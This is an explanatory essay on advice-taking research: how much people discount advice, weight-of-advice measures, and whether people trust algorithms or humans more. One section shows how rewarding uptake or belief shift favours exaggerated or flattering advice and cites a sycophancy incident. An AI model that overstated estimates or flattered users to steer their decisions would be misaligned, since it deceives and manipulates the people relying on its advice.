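# Designing AI advice for people who discount or reshape what they are told

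## What is the difference between good advice and a good decision?

AI systems often give estimates or recommendations to a person who then decides. For example, a hospital program estimates a patient's risk and a doctor picks the treatment, or a forecasting tool proposes next month's order and a shop manager places it, perhaps after changing the quantity. Psychologists have studied the same arrangement between people for decades under the name "advice taking". They call the person who makes the final decision the judge, and the person or system that gives advice the adviser. Most of their experiments use numerical estimates, so that researchers can measure exactly how much a judge's estimate changes after advice.

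Suppose a judge has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. The judge's initial estimate is 60, and an adviser then says 100. The judge moves 30% of the way toward the advice, a fairly typical response in experiments, and settles on 72. The decision is off by 28 even though the advice was exactly right.

The final answer is a weighted average of the judge's first estimate and the advice, 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 72, and their errors combine with the same weights. The judge's estimate was 40 too low and the advice was exactly right, so the final answer is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28 too low. More accurate advice cannot reduce this error, because the advice was already correct. The error comes from the judge's first estimate and the weight the judge kept on it.

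### The judge-adviser experiment

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a version of the standard experiment with 30 undergraduates and 15 questions about the dates of historical events. Each student first gave a best estimate for every question. The students then saw the questions again, each with their own earlier estimate and that of an adviser identified only by a letter. The computer drew the adviser's estimate at random from 50 answers that other students had given in an earlier study. The students then gave a final estimate and were free to use the advice or ignore it. They did not see the correct answers during the experiment. They earned a bonus of one Israeli shekel, about 30 US cents at the time, for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

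The first estimate records what the judge believed without help, and the bonus gives the judge a reason to make the best use of the advice. Without the bonus, a student who left every estimate unchanged might have wanted to finish early.

Experimenters choose the source of the advice according to what they want to learn. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) generated advice by raising or lowering each participant's own estimate by between 5% and 75%. This gave them full control over the distance between the advice and the participant's estimate, but the advice contained no new information about the true answer. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) wanted a task in which the right response to advice is known. Participants estimated a city's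 yearly rainfall from a few imperfect measurements, then received advice from a simulated colleague who had a stated number of separate, equally precise measurements. Their bonus rose in steps to three euros as the average error of their final estimates fell.

The method carries over to AI with little change. In an online game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants forecast figures for municipal tasks. They then received a number labelled as coming from an organisation's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and submitted a final forecast.

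### The weight of advice

Researchers usually summarise the judge's response in one score, the weight of advice, or WOA:

WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

WOA is how far the judge moves from the first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them. In the opening case, it is (72 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.3. A WOA of 0 means the judge kept the first estimate, 0.5 means the judge moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted the advice.

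The formula works whether the advice is above or below the judge's first estimate. In Yaniv's sample question, about the year the Suez Canal opened, the judge first answered 1905 and the adviser said 1830. If the judge then settled on 1880, the WOA would be (−25) / (−75), or one third. The canal opened in 1869, so the advice was 39 years out, slightly worse than the judge's own 36. Yet a judge who split the difference would land between 1867 and 1868, almost exactly right, because the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth. Poor advice could therefore lead to an excellent decision, the reverse of the 60 and 100 case, in which the advice was perfect and the decision poor.

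WOA is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. If a judge at 60 hears "60" and answers 60, nobody can tell whether the judge ignored the advice or adopted it completely. Schultze and Chen excluded four such trials from their first study. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, a small change can produce an extreme score. A judge who starts at 60, hears 61 and answers 62 scores 2. Scores can also be negative, as when a judge starts at 60, hears 100 and answers 50, which gives −0.25. Scores outside the range from 0 to 1 are rare, and researchers usually cap them at 0 or 1. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose estimating the weights by regression instead of using ratios like WOA.

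A score of 0 also does not prove that the advice had no effect. A judge who estimates 60, hears 62 and stays at 60 may become more confident in that estimate. Schultze and colleagues asked for confidence ratings before and after the advice to detect this.

A low WOA also doesn't prove that the judge made a mistake. Liu and Sinchaisri model a judge who weights each source by how precise it seems, with precision defined as the inverse of the variance of its errors. If the judge thinks the advice is r times as precise as their own prior belief, the sensible final answer is (initial + r × advice) / (1 + r), which makes the WOA r / (1 + r). A WOA of 0.3 therefore fits a judge who thinks the advice is a little under half as precise as their own view, though that judge may be underrating the adviser. Psychologists use the term egocentric discounting only when people give their own opinion more weight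 than its accuracy relative to the advice warrants, so identifying it requires a benchmark. In the rainfall task, if the judge and the adviser each average their measurements and the adviser has twice as many, the best WOA is two thirds.

### Four things an assistant could maximise

Someone who builds an assistant to advise this judge has to decide what counts as doing well. One measure is accuracy, or how close the advice is to the truth. Another is uptake, or how much people follow the advice, whether or not it is right. A developer can measure uptake by whether the user accepts the suggestion or by how far the user's belief moves toward it. The developer could also aim to improve the final decision, or the person's later judgment, meaning how well they do on the next problem without help.

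The opening case is enough to pull these apart. Take the same judge, with a first estimate of 60 and a true value of 100, and assume for simplicity that the judge moves 30% of the way toward whatever the assistant says. Real judges are less regular than that. Four possible messages then have these results:

| Advice | Error of the advice | Judge moves by | Final decision | Error of the decision |
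|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35 | 1.5 | 61.5 | 38.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 12 | 72 | 28 |
| 160 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| 250 | 150 | 57 | 117 | 17 |

The most accurate message is 100, and the least accurate is 250. Saying 250 moves the judge's belief the most, but well past the truth. Saying 160 produces the best decision, even though it is a less accurate estimate than 100 or 65. If this judge clicks "accept" only on suggestions within 10 of their own figure, they will accept only 65, which leads to the worst decision of the four. Whether an adviser who believes the answer is 100 may say 160 depends on honesty as well as arithmetic.

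More accurate advice can also lead to a worse decision when nobody overstates anything. Suppose two assistants both report what their data support. The first estimates 100 without giving reasons, and the judge moves 30% of the way, to 72. The second estimates 95 and explains its reasoning, and the judge moves 80% of the way, to 88. The second assistant's advice is less accurate, but it leads to a much better decision. High uptake doesn't guarantee a good decision either. If an assistant estimates 20 and the judge adopts that figure outright, the WOA is 1, but the judge's error doubles from 40 to 80. This is over-reliance, which means following advice when one's own judgment would have been better.

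Many decisions have no halfway point, such as whether a doctor orders a scan. For these, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) replaces the weight with an adherence level, in effect the probability that a person carries out the recommended action instead of the usual one. They distinguish the policy an algorithm recommends from the policy people end up following, which mixes the recommendation with existing practice. They say their aim is to improve the results of that mixture, not to raise adherence for its own sake.

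For questions with a right and a wrong answer, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) breaks the accuracy of an advised person into three parts. The final answer is right when the person and the AI were both right initially, when the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or when the person was wrong and accepted correct advice. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the person accepts correct advice 60% of the time when they were wrong, and wrong advice 30% of the time when they were right, the final answer is right 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.144 = 80.2% of the time. If the AI is instead right 90% of the time but the person accepts only 20% of its corrections, perhaps because it explains them badly, final accuracy drops to 73.3%. A person who accepted all advice would be exactly as accurate as the AI, so they would do better with either of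 these systems but worse with any AI that is right less than 70% of the time.

Advice can also affect a decision by changing how much the person investigates afterwards. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a fully rational person who hears the AI's advice and then chooses how much more information to gather, at a cost. Better advice can make the final decision worse, because it may persuade the person to stop looking even though the advice is not precise enough to replace what they would have found. For example, a house buyer whose assistant reports that a building is "probably sound" may reasonably skip the survey that would have revealed the damp. The buyer has saved the fee and may be better off on balance, so a worse decision is not necessarily a sign of foolish behaviour. However, a developer who tracks only how informative the advice is would not notice that the decision had got worse.

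The person's own later judgment has to be measured separately, because the table doesn't cover it. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, point out that advice on the distance from London to Rome might help someone who must later estimate the distance from Paris to Madrid. They therefore compare people's first estimates on new problems, made before any advice on those problems arrives, with the first estimates of people who never receive advice. The message of 160 looks risky by this measure. It gives the best decision of the four today, but it could also teach the judge that quantities of this kind are much higher than they are.

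### What it means to train a model on a reward

Developers shape an assistant's advice through training rather than writing it line by line. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is first trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. Developers then refine it in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

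Reinforcement learning, one of the main post-training methods, uses a reward, which is a number that measures how good a response was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update had made ChatGPT too eager to please, describes the procedure. The developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses using reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Each update usually changes the model's internal numerical settings only slightly, but repeating the cycle over many prompts shapes general habits as well as particular answers. In practice, developers combine several signals. OpenAI considers correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and says that the choice of signals and their weighting shape the model's behaviour.

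For the judge at 60, the procedure might start with a model that gives each of the four messages in the table a quarter of the time. If the reward is the accuracy of the advice, "100" scores highest and becomes more common with each round. An acceptance reward, based on whether the user approves the suggestion, favours "65". A belief-shift reward, based on how far the listener moves toward the message, favours "250". An outcome objective, based on the quality of the person's final decision, favours "160". The starting model and the judge are the same in every case. This can happen without the model intending to flatter or mislead anyone, because the update makes high-scoring messages more common whatever the reason for their score.

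These rewards also differ in what a developer must know to compute them. Acceptance requires only a record of clicks. Measuring how far the advice moved a person's belief requires their opinion before and after it. The accuracy of the advice requires the true answer, and the quality of the decision requires both the true answer and what the person did, which a chatbot's developer may never learn. Later judgment is even harder to measure, because someone has to test the person afterward without the assistant.

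## How heavily do people discount advice, and are they wrong to?

The judge in the opening example moved 30% of the way toward the advice. Experiments since the 1990s have mostly found average shifts between 20% and 50%, depending a good deal on what participants believe about the adviser.

### The size of the discount

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgment task, then replaced the feedback with advice. The judges shifted their estimates about 20% to 30% of the way toward the adviser's. They took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, as you would expect if they wanted to be accurate. But experienced judges also took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which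 Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way to share responsibility for a serious mistake. The weight of advice (WOA) therefore reflects more than how accurate the judge thinks the adviser is.

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how people weight advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. Participants could tell good advice from poor, but they discounted both. They formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, which suggests that advisers can lose a good reputation more easily than they can gain one.

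In Yaniv's later experiment with historical dates, the mean WOA was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged less than 0.5. The advisers came from the same student population, and their estimates were slightly better on average, with a mean error of 50 years against the participants' 56. The participants had no general reason to trust themselves more than their advisers, so their discounting was egocentric and not just a sensible response to weak advice.

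*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest summary of such experiments, combining 346 average WOAs from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. The pooled WOA was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. The true figure may be a little lower, because the pattern of results suggests that some studies with low WOAs were never published. Researchers also usually count negative scores as 0, which raises the averages.

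Bailey and colleagues then looked for characteristics of the judge or the task that predict WOA. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. When they tested the promising candidates together, only what experimenters had told participants about the adviser's quality still predicted WOA. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The joint test left out the actual accuracy of the advice, because the researchers could code it for only 35% of the results, so it doesn't show that people need a label to recognise good advice. In one of Yaniv's studies, participants gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed toward the truth than to advice that pointed away from it, without being told which was which.

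The type of question also mattered when participants knew nothing useful about the adviser. They moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as sales forecasts. Users are likely to discount an assistant's advice more on the first kind of question than on the second.

### Keeping, switching and averaging

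A mean WOA of 0.3 across ten judges could arise because each moved 30% of the way to the advice, or because seven ignored it and three adopted it outright. Real results lie between these extremes, but closer to the second than the average suggests. In Yaniv's first study, the WOA was about 0.3 or less in 58% of the 450 answers, about 0.7 or more in 22%, and between those values in only 20%.

In 2009, Soll and Larrick published four experiments on how people combine two estimates. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that their judges chose one estimate and dropped the other in close to 50% of cases, took a plain average in about 20%, and used some other weighting in more than 30%.

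A mean WOA of 0.3 can come from ten judges who each move 30% of the way to the advice, or from seven who keep their own estimates and three who switch to the adviser's. Suppose the judges and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Moving 30% of the way reduces the judges' average squared error by 42%, because the two sets of errors partly cancel. In the group that keeps or switches, the average squared error doesn't fall at all unless the judges can tell which of the two estimates is better.

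Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, therefore model the response in two stages. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, each with some probability. Only a judge who compromises goes on to choose a weight between 0 and 1. Average WOA is then:

mean WOA = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight when compromising

For example, if 45% of judges decline the advice, 10% adopt it and 45% compromise with an average weight of 0.45, the mean WOA is 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.30. A new way of presenting the advice might raise the mean to 0.40 by moving ten of every hundred judges from declining to adopting, without affecting those who compromise. A researcher who looks only at the mean could easily mistake this for a general increase in openness to advice.

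Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three earlier experiments with this model. In each, the WOAs peaked at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between, and people differed substantially in how often they chose one estimate or averaged the two. A developer who fits advice to "the 30% judge" may therefore be fitting it to a rare kind of person. The message of 160 in the opening example moved a judge from 60 to 90, but it would leave a judge who declines it at 60 and move one who adopts it to 160, further from the truth than before.

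### How distance changes the response

The same person also responds differently to near and distant advice. In Yaniv's second study, with 48 participants, the advice was on average 24, 50 or 94 years away from the participant's own date. Among the more knowledgeable half, WOA fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.27 and then 0.17. The less knowledgeable half showed no such decline (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). It takes knowledge of the period to see that a date a century from one's own is probably wrong, and people who are guessing have little of it.

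Three distance bands were too coarse to show what happens when advice is very close. Schultze and colleagues tested advice at fifteen distances, from 5% to 75% away from the judge's own estimate. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals, with advice supposedly from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 on the task. For the nearest advice, WOA was low and the students kept their own estimates about 80% of the time. WOA rose steeply as the gap widened, then declined slowly. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, showed the same pattern.

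Distant advice can move people further in absolute terms even as WOA falls. A judge who moves 40% of the way toward advice 10 units away shifts by 4 units, while one who moves 25% of the way toward advice 60 units away shifts by 15. In the experiment with capitals, the absolute shift grew almost in proportion to the distance, up to a distance of 75%. Within that range, an adviser who wanted to move people as far as possible would do best to exaggerate.

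Students seldom changed their estimates in response to the nearest advice, but it made them more confident. The gain in confidence shrank as the advice got further from their own estimates and disappeared at a gap of about 35% to 40%.

People can reasonably become more confident when someone independently reaches a similar figure, but they also become more confident when agreement is weak evidence. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) gave some judges the opinions of three randomly chosen advisers and gave others three opinions chosen because they were close to the judge's own. The second group saw agreement only because of how the experimenters had selected the opinions. Those judges were still much more likely to keep their first estimates, and they could end up more confident in less accurate judgments.

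People select advice in a similar way themselves when advisers disagree. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky showed participants two, four or eight opinions, and participants greatly discounted those far from their own. The advice still improved their judgments substantially, though it would have helped more if they had given the distant opinions more weight.

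### Do people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it?

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the adviser's. On this account, the more reasons someone can recall for an estimate, the more weight they should give it. In his first study, students with above-average accuracy gave advice less weight than the others did (a WOA of 0.20, against 0.33), as this account predicts.

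If people's own opinions keep them from using advice well, hearing the advice before forming an opinion should help. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this by asking people to estimate the calories in foods. People who could not form an independent estimate first used others' opinions in a less self-centred way, and their answers were more accurate. The result fits Yaniv's explanation, but also any other account in which people favour an opinion because it is their own.

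Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tried to separate possible explanations for discounting. Their participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, so they evidently knew how to average. They had the same feedback about accuracy in both cases. Taking away the information participants had used for their first estimates should have made it harder for them to reconstruct their reasons, but it did not weaken discounting.

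*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each answer again beside "another participant's" answer. On some questions the labels were secretly switched, so participants saw their own earlier answer presented as advice and a different number presented as their own. Between 16% and 32% of participants in the four experiments said afterward that they had noticed the switch, and the analysis excluded them.

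These participants favoured a number falsely presented as their own answer over "advice" that was really their own estimate. If people favour their own estimates because they remember good reasons for them, the participants should have preferred the "advice". In the first experiment, where the experimenters had made up the false answer, they moved only 39% of the way toward their real estimate. In the second, where the false answer was one the participant had given for another country, they moved only 26%. On ordinary questions in that experiment, they moved 20% of the way toward the advice, which was the correct life expectancy.

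People might still have invented reasons for the number labelled as theirs. In the fourth experiment, Trouche and colleagues asked participants to answer as quickly as possible, to leave less time for inventing reasons, and found no less discounting. But participants still took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 in the untimed version, which is long enough to think of a reason. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people weigh the actual reasons behind each estimate, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they justify their number afterwards.

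### Do people overrate their own ability?

A WOA of 0.3 is consistent with a judge believing the advice is less than half as precise as their own view. If the adviser is equally accurate, overconfidence alone could produce this weight. Soll and Mannes asked participants to rate themselves and their advisers, and participants consistently overrated themselves relative to the advisers. But the discounting persisted after the researchers adjusted for those ratings. A 2026 fact-checking experiment, discussed later, also found that people were overconfident in their own information.

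Trouche and colleagues tested for the effect indirectly, reasoning that people who perform better usually think better of their own performance and so should discount more if self-assessment drives discounting. They found no relation between accuracy and weight of advice (WOA). This conflicts with Yaniv's finding that knowledgeable students discount more, perhaps because the tasks differed. Life expectancies fall in a narrow range that most people roughly know, whereas Yaniv's less accurate students were off by 66 years on average. Overconfidence probably accounts for part of the discount, but the evidence from Soll and Mannes shows that it isn't the whole explanation.

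### Counting the same evidence twice

A judge and an adviser often rely on some of the same evidence. When a radiologist and an AI system read the same X-ray, their readings are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Economists call the failure to account for this overlap "correlation neglect."

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example of how much it can matter whether a doctor's and an AI's errors are independent. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one flags a patient, the probability of disease is only 6.5%. If both do and their errors are independent, it rises to 83.1%. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw in the scan, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%.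 A doctor who treats that flag as independent will put the probability at 83.1% and may start treatment.

In Amin and colleagues' model, a person and an AI each see a selection of small, equally informative pieces of evidence. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They show that the benefit of AI advice equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for using the advice badly. If the penalty is larger than the value of the new information, the person would decide better without the advice.

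For example, suppose a doctor knows ten findings about a patient, and an AI bases its estimate on the average of five of those ten. The AI adds no new information, so the doctor would be right to ignore its estimate entirely. A doctor who thinks the AI's five findings are additional will give its estimate a third of the weight, because five is a third of fifteen. The five shared findings then count twice, and the doctor's average squared error rises by 11%.

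Whether an assistant helps such a person depends on the overlap. When the overlap is low, even people who neglect it gain from the advice. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a strong enough one improves them. Amin and colleagues find that when the overlap is high, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the human or the AI should decide alone. They argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same pool of evidence. New sensors or new kinds of data could change the overlap.

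Agarwal and colleagues' 2023 experiment with radiologists suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Amin and colleagues report that the AI's predictions made diagnoses worse in some circumstances because the radiologists combined the predictions imperfectly with their own information. Amin and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence of correlation neglect.

Correlation neglect does not explain why people discount advisers who are as well informed as they are, though. If judge and adviser have equally good evidence, the best weight on the advice is 0.5 whether or not the evidence overlaps, so a judge who wrongly assumes independence would still choose 0.5. Neglecting overlap leads people to give too much weight to a weaker adviser, as in the case of the ten findings, and too little to a stronger one. When advisers are weak and mostly repeat what the judge knows, a habit of discounting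 can offset the excess weight.

### Is caution sensible outside the laboratory?

Advisers in laboratory experiments rarely have any reason to mislead, whereas in ordinary life some are careless and others have something to gain. Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but argues that the experiments pose too narrow a problem. Participants also live in a world where trusting too readily can turn out very badly, and they may bring habits from it into the laboratory.

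Trouche and colleagues propose a similar explanation, vigilant conservatism. They argue that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them because a speaker's interests seldom match the listener's perfectly. By default, people favour what they already believe, but they become less wary when the speaker seems competent and honest or offers a good argument. In several experiments, people discounted advice less when they could exchange arguments with the adviser. The explanation also fits the findings that an adviser's description is the best predictor of WOA and that advisers easily lose a good reputation.

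It doesn't take much bad advice to justify the usual discount. Suppose that nine advisers in ten are exactly as accurate as the judge, the tenth is typically wrong by 3.8 times as much, and the judge can't tell them apart. The average squared error of the advice is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 14.4, or about 2.3 times that of the judge. The best fixed WOA is 1 / (1 + 2.3), which is 0.3. A judge who moved halfway toward every adviser would do worse than one who applied the usual discount.

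That calculation makes the habit look reasonable, but it does not establish where the habit came from. The label-switching experiments are also hard to explain as vigilance. If people compare advice with what they already believe, they should have welcomed "advice" that matched their real earlier answer. Instead they favoured the number labelled as their own, which suggests that much of the discounting depends on whose answer people think it is. A general wariness is also indiscriminate. Yaniv's participants discounted their advisers' answers even though they knew the advisers were fellow students who had simply answered the same questions.

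### What discounting costs

Yaniv estimated the loss directly. He knew the correct dates, so he could calculate the best WOA for each answer. It averaged 0.44, compared with the students' actual 0.27. He then recalculated their final estimates with 0.17 more weight on every piece of advice. Their errors would have been only 3% to 6% smaller, which was not a statistically significant difference. The weight they actually gave the advice had already reduced their average error by 20%, from 56 years to 45.

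Bednarik and Schultze's formula shows why the loss was so small and when it would be larger. They assume that the errors of judge and adviser are independent and average out to zero. The best WOA then follows the same rule of weighting by precision as before, so a judge whose adviser is three times as precise should move 75% of the way. Let m be the adviser's error variance divided by the judge's. For any weight w on the advice, the judge's remaining squared error, as a fraction of what it was before the advice, is:

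(1 − w)² + w² × m

The table applies this to a judge who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, one who always averages, and one who uses the best weight.

| Adviser's typical error, compared with the judge's | Best WOA | Squared error left at WOA 0.3 | Squared error left by averaging | Squared error left at best WOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
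| Half as large | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| One fifth as large | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

When the adviser is as accurate as the judge, discounting the advice cuts the judge's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) by 24%, compared with 29% for averaging the two estimates. Discounting beats averaging once the adviser's typical error is more than about 1.2 times the judge's. If the adviser's error is twice the judge's, averaging makes the judge less accurate than having no advice, while discounting still improves accuracy a little.

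A judge rarely knows exactly how their ability compares with the adviser's, so Bednarik and Schultze also calculated what happens when the judge misperceives the ratio. Across a sizeable range of errors, weighting by perceived ability still beats plain averaging. But for a judge who overrates their own relative precision threefold, averaging is better when judge and adviser are close in ability, and choosing one estimate is better when the adviser is far superior.

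In the bottom rows of the table, judges who discount advice miss much of the accuracy they could gain from it, as the judge in the opening example did. When an adviser's typical error is a fifth of the judge's, a judge who moves 30% of the way to the advice reduces their error by 30%, but adopting the advice would have reduced it by 80%. Describing the adviser as an expert helps, but the average WOA for advisers who sound good is 0.48, so 52% of the original error would remain even if the advice were perfect.

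People who discount advice also lose more accuracy as the number of advisers grows. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. With eight independent advisers as good as the judge, an equal average of all nine estimates would leave 11% of the judge's squared error. Giving the eight a combined weight of 0.3 leaves 50%, hardly better than the 58% left after giving one adviser that weight.

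## Do people discount advice from machines more than advice from people?

Most of the advisers in the experiments so far were human, or participants believed they were. Experiments have found that people sometimes rely less on advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and sometimes rely on it more, which they call algorithm appreciation. The builder of an AI assistant therefore cannot measure one further, fixed discount for machine advice and allow for it.

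### After people see the algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 participants to act as a university admissions officer. Participants read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of several real business-school applicants and forecast how well the applicant later did compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. One group first saw how the model performed on 15 applicants, another saw how their own forecasts performed, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

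Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and when the choice was between the model and another participant. Across the five studies, participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had seen it outperform the human.

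People seem to lose confidence in a machine more readily than in a person after seeing mistakes. In all four studies that tested this, participants became less confident in the model after seeing it perform, but seeing the human perform reduced confidence in the human in only one. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience of the model expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Disappointment doesn't fully explain the loss of confidence, because even among participants who still expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, 55% bet on it after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it.

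### The same number under a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave participants the same advice and varied only its stated source. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound too low. The average WOA was 0.45 when they were told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people. The judge who starts at 60 and hears "100" would end at 78 with the algorithm's advice and 72 with the human advice. The difference was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, the researchers on average expected people to favour the human advice.

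People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still underuse it more. In a further experiment, participants learned either that the advice came from one randomly chosen person or that it came from an algorithm that had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a WOA of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. Logg and colleagues put the best weights at 0.5 and 1, respectively, so participants fell short by 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

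Logg and colleagues asked 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals to make the same estimates and forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. Because the professionals resisted advice from either source, presenting an AI assistant to them as a human colleague would probably not have helped much.

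The two sets of results are consistent. Nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or were indifferent. People therefore tend to start out trusting an algorithm at least as much as a person, but when it errs they lose that trust more quickly than they lose trust in a person who errs.

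People are also more willing to choose an algorithm over another person than over themselves. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone's past performance, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of machines is the ordinary preference for one's own answer, which Trouche and colleagues also found in their label-switching experiments.

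### Which tasks people want to leave to a machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and they see no need for a personal approach. Otherwise, they prefer a human. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews because they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

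In the analysis, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) when both conditions held. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). Both preferences are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?* splits the results four ways. The figures below leave out eight outliers, and the last column gives the range in which about four in five new studies should fall.

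| AI seen as more capable? | Personal approach needed? | Average preference for AI (d) | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Only the second row lets us predict the direction of the next result with much confidence. Even on the tasks that suit AI best, a new study could easily find mild aversion. A designer can't tell from an assistant's row alone how its users will respond.

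The data are a limited guide to how people respond to current assistants. According to MIT Sloan, coders rather than participants rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how personal the task was. The included articles also date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found an average aversion of about 0.2 standard deviations across 440 results, and concluded that the resistance is changing rapidly and often depends on how researchers study it.

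### When people have to act, and what the AI recommends

The answer depends partly on whether a study asks participants to decide whether to take the advice. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a research summary from the American Marketing Association (AMA), describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders rated human and AI advice about equally, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human ones but were more willing to adopt a plan that a human recommended. The preference weakened when the decision had little personal relevance, which may be why participants guessing a stranger's weight were willing to follow an algorithm.

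Users could therefore raise no objection to an assistant's advice in a satisfaction survey and still be reluctant to act on it. In the 163-study analysis, too, appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour.

People's response can also depend on what the AI recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports two randomised experiments, a field study and an interview study of experts who assess investments. AI advice significantly changed the experts' evaluations when it recommended against investing, but not when it recommended investing. Human advice produced no such asymmetry. The experts thought AI could apply explicit criteria, which are enough to rule a company out, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into rules. They thought a recommendation to invest required both. When the AI recommended investing, they examined the tacit criteria themselves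 and often reached a different view.

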